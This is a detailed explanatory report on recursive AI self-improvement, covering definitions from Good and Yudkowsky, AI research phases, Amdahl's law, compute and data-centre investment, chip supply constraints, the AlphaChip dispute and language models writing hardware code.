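# Recursive AI self-improvement: the feedback loops from hardware investment to autonomous model development

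## How AI models are built and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process by which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which then help more with the systems after them. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment about a machine that redesigns itself. By 2026, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were using the term for something they try to measure internally, as their engineers hand their newest models much of the coding, testing and data preparation for the next ones. Each contribution is part of a feedback loop in which a more capable model improves some input to AI development, and that input yields a more capable model. The speed of a loop depends on the steps involved in making a model.

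### How a large model comes into being

The Belfer Center at Harvard defines a large language model as a system that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and generate text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). To make one, a developer first links many thousands of specialised chips inside data centres. The chips can be of different kinds. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models on hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Willison (2026) noted from the company's video for investors. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much.

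Engineers then write the training code, which feeds data to the model, measures the error of each prediction, calculates which changes to the model would reduce the error, and divides the arithmetic among the chips so that few are idle. The code also saves the state of the run at intervals so that training doesn't have to restart from the beginning when a chip fails.

In pre-training, the model processes a huge collection of text that staff have gathered and cleaned. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. *Understanding AI*, an online primer, compares pre-training to a loop in a program that changes the parameters slightly on each pass. The resulting model is good at continuing a text and has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

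Post-training supplies that tendency. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of tasks paired with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The tasks sit inside artificial environments, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likens to video games that a model can play an enormous number of times. The score comes from a verifier, which is a test, program, measurement or other model that decides whether an output is correct or better.

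Developers also run many small experiments around these large runs. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of code and prose would make better pre-training data. She trains two small models, one on each mixture, and compares them. If the new mixture wins, she repeats the test with larger models before asking for the change to go into the main run, because advantages at small scale often vanish at large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the same sequence in general terms: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay everything else.

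Before release, the developer evaluates the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and tests it for dangerous abilities. After release, the developer runs the model on servers for customers, often inside a harness, which is software that breaks a large project into tasks the model can handle. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it write, run and correct code over many steps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A company can therefore complete the development cycle, from deciding what to try next to having a new model in use, internally, so the feedback loop doesn't have to wait for public release.

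### Three uses of compute, and one way to need less of it

AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate inputs. Training compute produces the final model. Experimental compute runs trials like the one with the two data mixtures. Inference compute runs finished models, including the agents that help with research. The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a company has to divide their time between uses such as answering customers' questions and running experiments.

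Better methods can substitute for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Reaching GPT-2's level of prediction error took about 700 times less training time in 2026 than in 2019, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. They acknowledge that this measure is narrow, and that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their predictions and whether a method that works for small models still works for large ones.

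### The six phases of AI research

The sequence from chips to release describes what happens to a model, but it describes people's daily work less well, because writing experiment code is much the same work whether the experiment concerns pre-training or post-training. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, decided against organising research work by training stage in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It instead sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases, modelling its list on O\*NET, the American database that economists use to break about 1,000 jobs into tasks.

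| Phase | What it covers | In the data-mixture example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Is the mixture worth a week of chips? |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which mixtures to compare, at what model sizes |
| Build | Code and datasets | Assembling both mixtures, writing the training script |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Launching the runs and restarting those that crash |
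| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Is the difference real or noise? |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Persuading the team behind the main run |

Epoch AI split a task in two where AI might take over the two parts at very different times, and rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). The ratings are staff opinions, which Epoch AI calls subjective. The list is also limited because it describes how humans do research. AI systems might skip some tasks, such as writing memos for one another, or make progress in ways that no task on the list resembles.

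OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify the output of its own coding agents. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Much of that planning requires research judgement (often called "taste"), the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve further work.

### From Good's argument to the present definitions

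The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic statement of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a 1951 book review, he had already suggested that a machine would probably go from inferior to superior to a man once it "could do its own programming". The 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

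The argument depends most on the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion", which is also its weakest step. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if some input other than intelligence runs short. For example, a machine twice as clever as its designer might need four times the effort to produce the next advance.

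Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended Good's argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement"; Cunningham and colleagues think he may have coined it. He used it specifically for an AI that understands and rewrites the algorithm it runs on. According to the *recursive self improvement* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum he founded, the process is recursive because the agent improves its *ability to improve itself*, so its gains grow at each step instead of staying steady. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

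The LessWrong entry predicted that neural networks would have more difficulty improving themselves than a "seed AI" designed for the purpose, but every leading company now builds neural networks. Today's models help people write training code, make data and run trials to produce a different model, rather than working out how to rewrite their own parameters. Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement would either flatline or run away is hard to test against this process because people are still involved in several steps.

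Present-day writers use "RSI" in at least three senses, and much apparent disagreement about whether it has begun comes from mixing them.

In the broadest sense, RSI is any feedback from AI to AI development. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. RSI in this sense is already happening. But the definition is very wide, since almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues remark. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see the use of AI tools in research that people still direct as a mundane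 step, comparable to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

Others reserve the term for full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy, and the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies it to a process that needs no human intervention. Nobody has publicly shown such a system. The threshold may not be visible before or after it is crossed. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event.

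Instead of using the term, Cunningham and colleagues ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. This depends on how much each gain in capability contributes to the next. It is a separate question from automation, because progress could accelerate for years while people still chose the direction, and a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the ability of its AI researchers.

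Below, RSI without a qualifier has the broad sense.

### Why the help arrives unevenly

AI first takes over work whose results arrive quickly and are easy to check, for two reasons that reinforce each other. First, a model can practise a task at scale only if a verifier can score its attempts, and checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Transformer gives the example of mathematics, where an AI can generate many problems, keep only those whose answers check out, and use them to train its successors. Second, people can delegate such work safely. An engineer can hand over a bug fix when a test suite will show within minutes whether it worked. She has no such check for the choice of next year's research programme, because the result arrives a year later and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

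Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already rated engineering tasks as easier to automate than generating ideas. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) observed that AI advances mostly by experiment rather than theory, and that many of the tasks in building experiments are easy to specify and measure. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained wherever the work involved choosing goals.

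OpenAI's figures from the autumn of 2026 only partly fit the rule that checkable work comes first, which implies that agents should do best at code. Its agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. By phase, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). One likely explanation is that "code" covers very different things. A test can check a single function in seconds, whereas serving software has to stay fast and stable under real customer load, which is expensive to test. Researchers may also give agents harder assignments in coding than elsewhere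 because agents are good at it, which would lower the success rate.

### The loops in order

Seven feedback loops connect a capable model to its successor. Loops that involve only software can run much faster than those that depend on factories and capital markets.

1. Better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, data centres and power.
2. AI helps to design and manufacture the chips themselves.
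3. AI writes and runs the code that trains models.
4. AI generates, selects and grades training data.
5. AI builds and improves the tools that researchers, human or artificial, work with.
6. Teams of AI agents carry out research projects, from hypothesis to result.
7. A model develops its successor without human help, which is RSI in Anthropic's sense.

### Amdahl's law

A large gain in one of these loops can make surprisingly little difference to the whole. The reason is a piece of arithmetic that the computer architect Gene Amdahl applied in the 1960s to machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction $p$ of it becomes $s$ times faster while the rest stays as it was. The job now takes $(1-p) + p/s$, so the overall speed-up is

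$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 80% of the work of making a model becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6, times faster. Making that 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup only to 4.8, and even if it took no time, the speedup would be 5. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work helps more than any further speedup of the 80%, making the whole process 5.3 times faster.

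The untouched fifth of the work now takes up 71% of the time, up from 20%, and limits the speed of the whole process. At Anthropic, the people who review code became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code than before. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and that compute may matter more as other limits ease.

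Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job, but the work in a research laboratory changes. When labour is cheap, people run more experiments in parallel and take on jobs they would otherwise have left undone. At Anthropic, these have included exploratory tools and clean-up that teams had put off for years. Some of this extra work may improve the next model, but it does not reduce the work that was already required. If the main training run takes two months, engineers who write code ten times faster still wait two months for it to finish, unless their code makes the training more efficient.

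## Investment in chips, data centres and power

With more chips, a developer can finish a two-month training run sooner, or train a larger model in the same time. In the first feedback loop, a more capable model can do more work that customers will pay for, so the developer's revenue rises, and so do investors' expectations of future revenue. The developer spends the money from customers and investors on chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. With the added compute, it trains a better model, runs more experiments, and runs more copies of its existing models, including agents that help with research. The better model then brings in more revenue.

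This loop would work even if people did all the research and wrote all the training code, as long as better models earn more than worse ones.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop at two scales. Within a company, growing revenue pays for more chips and data, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Across the economy, AI raises total output, which can finance more investment.

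### From revenue to chips

Anthropic's growth shows the company-scale loop at its fastest. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

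Revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly kept up with their computing power. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts revenue growth at four to five times a year and growth in computing power at three to four times. If revenue grew more slowly than the cost of compute, outside money would have to fund a larger share of each successive round of the loop.

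Cloud companies do much of the building, both to rent capacity to AI developers and for their own use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion over the full year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the 2025 total at about $410 billion, so spending is growing about 1.8-fold in a year. These totals include some non-AI spending, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses.

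Cloud revenue has also grown fast, but more slowly than investment. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported year-on-year growth of 63% at Google's cloud business, 40% at Microsoft's Azure and 28% at Amazon's in early 2026. The companies are betting that later revenue will make up the difference, and shareholders have become more selective about which of these bets they support. In July 2026, Microsoft's market value rose by $450 billion in a day after it reported its fastest cloud growth in four years, while Meta's shares fell nearly 8% after it combined a weak sales forecast with large spending commitments. A Wells Fargo analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* said that investors now wanted to see a return, whereas a year or so earlier they had mostly cared how much a company could spend and build.

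### How much compute the money buys

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI put growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first ChatGPT boom coincided with Nvidia's H100 chip. Its older figure of 3.3-fold a year measured growth in all available capacity since 2022, so it included that surge. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appeared in the sales figures.

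The growth rates of spending and computing power are roughly consistent with each other. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.8-fold growth in spending, that gives about 2.4-fold growth in computing power. Most of the increase therefore comes from higher spending, and the rest from better chips.

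Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in arithmetic operations had grown 2.6-fold. The rates differ because Epoch AI's index for inference also includes memory and the links between chips, since a chip running a model spends much of its time moving data. The higher figure matters for AI research because inference capacity limits how many agents can work at once.

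How much capability does the extra compute produce? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this using the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experimental compute drives the gains in efficiency. If the two kinds of compute grow in step, the result is

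$$g_{\text{horizon}} = c \times g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the time horizon. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Time horizon rose with compute in nearly the way the model predicts, across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top.

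The forecast has AI models reaching a one-month time horizon in 2033 if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, rather than 2029 on the old trend. These dates are probably too late. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Compute growth hasn't sped up to match. The forecast also assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research.

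### Factories, power stations and permits

The delay between deciding to buy compute and using it grows with the size of the purchase. In 2025, Epoch AI made these rough estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
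| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors also have to wait longer to learn whether the last round paid off, so Epoch AI expected them to invest in steps and compute growth to slow soon. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to around 2035 to account for longer lead times.

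The slowdown hasn't reached OpenAI yet. Its compute spending grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025 and was due to triple in 2026. But a single developer can grow quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's capacity would probably grow roughly fourfold for another year, compared with 2.6-fold for the industry. At those rates, a group of companies that started with a fifth of the world's AI compute would have all of it within four years.

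**Chip factories.** An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading logic dies and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. Production of logic dies, memory and packaging has to expand together, and the bottleneck has shifted among them. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By the spring of 2026, CNAS considered logic and memory the main bottlenecks.

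TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which supply the newest AI designs, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year they were running at or above 100%, partly because the company delayed maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, mostly because of the clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Customers booked the entire output of one planned TSMC factory in Arizona before construction began. Memory production is no easier to expand. High-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

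These manufacturers could have started building sooner. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They were wary of overbuilding because customers had double-booked orders during the pandemic and then needed fewer chips. A half-empty factory can ruin its owner, and TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The feedback loop therefore depends on companies that carry much of the risk and may not share the AI developers' optimism.

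**Electricity.** AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips needs roughly as much power as before, and total demand rises with spending. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have taken two to six years to build. Connecting a data centre to the grid may also require the utility to build lines and substations, though a developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site.

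According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before the chip shortage became more pressing. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip factories less reason to expand.

**Construction.** The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that one site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reported.

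**Permits and local opposition.** Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expected them to matter less in the current political climate. Local residents who object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills can also delay zoning approval or persuade a council to refuse it. A developer that cancels a project after a refusal loses the time spent on it and has to start again elsewhere.

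**Borrowing.** By mid-2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies have to fund any spending above that cash flow by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. The Bank of England warned that AI financing had become complex and circular, which made trouble in one area more likely to spread (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

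Borrowing lets investment grow faster than revenue, but it can also reverse the feedback loop. If revenue disappoints, lenders charge more, companies buy fewer chips, and the next model improves by less. In a December 2025 working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argued that revenue would never justify the $5 trillion of data-centre investment planned for 2026–2030. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the months after he wrote, which is evidence against his argument, but most of that $5 trillion has yet to earn anything.

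### What money can and cannot speed up

The boom could start quickly because much of the capacity already existed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how, before ChatGPT, factories made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. AI companies could then outbid other industries for production. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production.

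That 12% seems to leave plenty of room for growth, yet logic chips were in short supply a few months later. One likely reason is that the newest AI chips need particular production lines, where other customers have already booked much of the capacity. TSMC also reserves some of its output for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

Money can also speed up construction. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects normally take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before raising the funds or, as Meta has decided to do, keep old servers in use for longer.

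Once the factories are full, however, extra money mostly raises prices and changes who gets the chips. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. In their company-scale loop, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing firm can buy more chips without raising their price much. This is reasonable for one firm but not when every large developer tries to expand at once. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but these take years to open.

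### Whether AI investment can outgrow the economy

Spending on AI couldn't grow faster than the economy indefinitely, even if every factory and power station opened on time. The four cloud companies plan to spend about 0.6% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion in 2026. If their spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year while the world economy grew 5% a year in money terms, it would pass a quarter of world output after about seven years. That is roughly the share the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Growth in spending would have to slow well before then.

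A slowdown would also affect the wider economy. The St. Louis Fed, cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, so a company that spends $200 billion every year adds nothing to growth after the first year. According to TechSpot, George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank concluded that investment would have to stay "parabolic" to keep contributing to growth, and thought this highly unlikely.

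The usual reply is that AI would make the economy itself grow faster. 80,000 Hours explains that people today can reinvest extra output in machines but can't use it to produce more workers, and a second factory is of little use without staff. If AI systems and robots could do the work, investment would add workers as well as machines. Doubling both would roughly double output, and the proceeds could pay for the next doubling. In one Epoch AI model that 80,000 Hours cites, general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would raise growth to 30% a year.

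The reply depends on AI being able to replace workers across most of the economy, including in physical jobs. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that robots may remain unable to do enough tasks, that governments may forbid them to, and that financial markets don't currently predict faster growth. Even 30% economic growth would be far below the current growth in AI spending. In the example above, AI spending would still reach a quarter of world output in between eleven and twelve years, instead of about seven.

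Growth in spending on compute has to fall towards the growth rate of the economy. If chips keep improving at the present rate, the amount of compute bought would then grow about 1.4-fold a year in an economy growing at 5%, or 1.7-fold in one growing at 30%, compared with 2.5-fold now. Faster growth would require chips to improve more quickly.

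## AI in chip design and manufacturing

A better chip does more computation for the same money and electricity. In the second feedback loop, AI models help engineers design and manufacture better chips, which developers use to train and run better models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, though Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is closer to 1.3-fold. This loop speeds up AI development only if AI raises that growth rate or brings each new generation of chips into use sooner.

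### From specification to volume production

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must compute and the limits on its power, area and cost. Architects then decide how to divide the chip among arithmetic units, memory and the links between them. They have to guess which AI models customers will be running when the chip arrives, perhaps three years later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could evaluate thousands of candidate architectures in weeks, whereas a human team needs months or years. People still define the architectures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

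Next, engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This code, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies how values move between the chip's storage elements at each clock tick. To verify the design, engineers simulate it and look for behaviour that departs from the specification. Language models now help with both jobs. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, often with more than half spent on verification. They give no source for these figures, and they work at Verkor, a start-up that builds agents to speed up chip design.

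Software then converts the RTL into a network of logic gates, and layout engineers position the components on the silicon and route the wires between them. If a signal arrives too late, they move components or ask for a change to the RTL, which then needs verifying again. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares layouts made by reinforcement learning with layouts that a production team spent several weeks making by hand. Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of chip-design software, added machine learning to their tools in the early 2020s. Tom's Hardware reports that their customers had used it to complete hundreds of designs by 2024.

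At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the circuit. It then builds up the chip on a silicon wafer and packages it with memory. AI helps calculate the mask patterns and tune the machines, but every wafer must still go through every step.

OpenAI's first chip, an inference chip called Jalapeño that it developed with Broadcom, shows how long chip development takes. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that work began with hiring in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in November 2025. By late August 2026 the team had spent about three months testing real chips, which leaves roughly six months after tape-out for fabrication and packaging. A revised version was already in the factory. OpenAI plans to deploy the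 first chips by the end of 2026, but most of the output is due only towards the end of 2027.

A new chip also needs kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on it. AI has already saved time on this work after tape-out. OpenAI used its own coding agent to get three models from outside its original plan running fast on the Jalapeño chip within two months, according to the company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

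### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip handles only the part of chip layout that involves positioning macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. It was an early example of an AI system helping to design the chips that AI runs on.

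Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how it works. The software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the small logic cells into clusters. A reinforcement-learning agent then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, a conventional algorithm arranges the clusters, and the software calculates a cost. With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, this is

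$$\text{cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

where density measures crowding of components and congestion measures crowding of wires. The agent's reward is the negative of the cost. Because no reward arrives until every macro is in place, the agent can't easily tell which placements helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for its low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a great many attempts to learn.

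Google has its AlphaChip agent practise on other chip blocks before it lays out a new one. On Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without this practice needed 48 hours to approach the result a practised one reached in six, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). Goldie and Mirhoseini led the original work. They report that Google used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of the TPU, its own AI chip: 10 in the v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. Google also used seven in its Axion processor. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has extended the method for its own products, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

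Critics objected that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. One was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. A 2022 study inside Google reported that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip, but a company committee decided the data didn't support this conclusion and declined to publish the study. Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with public designs. Igor Markov, a co-author of the internal study, then drew on both studies in a critique that alleged misconduct. *Nature* opened an investigation, and an outside expert retracted a commentary that had praised the work, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* recounts. In September 2024 the journal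 published an addendum that upheld the paper.

Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's group hadn't run the published method. They said it had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, stopped training early, and tested on older chip technology. Cheng's group answered that it couldn't reproduce the practice stage because the 20 TPU blocks Google had used were not public, according to Communications of the ACM. Goldie and colleagues also cite a blind test at Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial layout program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties each. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison.

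Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their study to answer most of these objections. They started from the pre-trained agent that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added 7-nanometre designs. Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven and a lower cost-function score in six. AlphaChip did better in six cases on total timing violations, which measure how late signals arrive. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. On one large processor, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing. By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by an outside group.

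One study compared 30 good layouts of the same design and found a rank correlation of 0.40 between final wirelength and the cost that AlphaChip is trained to minimize. The cost's correlation with the two timing measures was below 0.1, so an agent can get better at lowering the cost without making a faster chip.

The public tests give good reason to doubt that AlphaChip is better than the best conventional methods. However, they can't show how it performs on Google's own blocks, where its training is most relevant. Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts doesn't show that another program would have done worse. Both sides have commercial interests. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a chip-design company. Even if all of Google's claims are right, AlphaChip shortens a process that takes years by only weeks.

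### Language models that write and check hardware code

Language models have improved quickly at writing RTL. In June 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a benchmark of 783 problems written by human experts, found that no leading model solved more than 34% of its code-generation problems at the first attempt. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra with access to tools solved 95.7% to 99.4% of the problems on three existing benchmarks, according to *BEHAVE*. It solved 85% on the paper's own, harder benchmark.

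Some of the gain comes from letting models test their work. In *VeriTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81.4% of 156 standard problems by itself and all of them with a method for exploring how the circuit behaves over time. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng et al., 2026) describes an agent that Nvidia researchers built on GPT-5.3. The agent edits the code, runs the benchmark's tests, reads the errors and tries again, keeping a version only if it passes the tests. It solved 47.8% of the problems in its first round and eventually all of them, excluding one with a faulty test. Its score on code completion rose from 3.2% to 100%, but this took 82 rounds.

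Engineers on real chip projects don't start with a complete set of tests. They have to write the tests themselves, and they can't test every possible state, since a circuit with only 100 bits of storage has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. *DVBench* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) measures how well AI agents write these tests. It gives each agent a specification and a simulator that runs the correct design without revealing its code. The agent has to list the features to test, plan the tests and build a complete test environment, including a reference model that predicts the right output. The benchmark then runs that environment on the correct design and on ten versions with planted bugs. One bug, for example, makes a data queue drop repeated values, which a test reveals only if it sends the same value twice.

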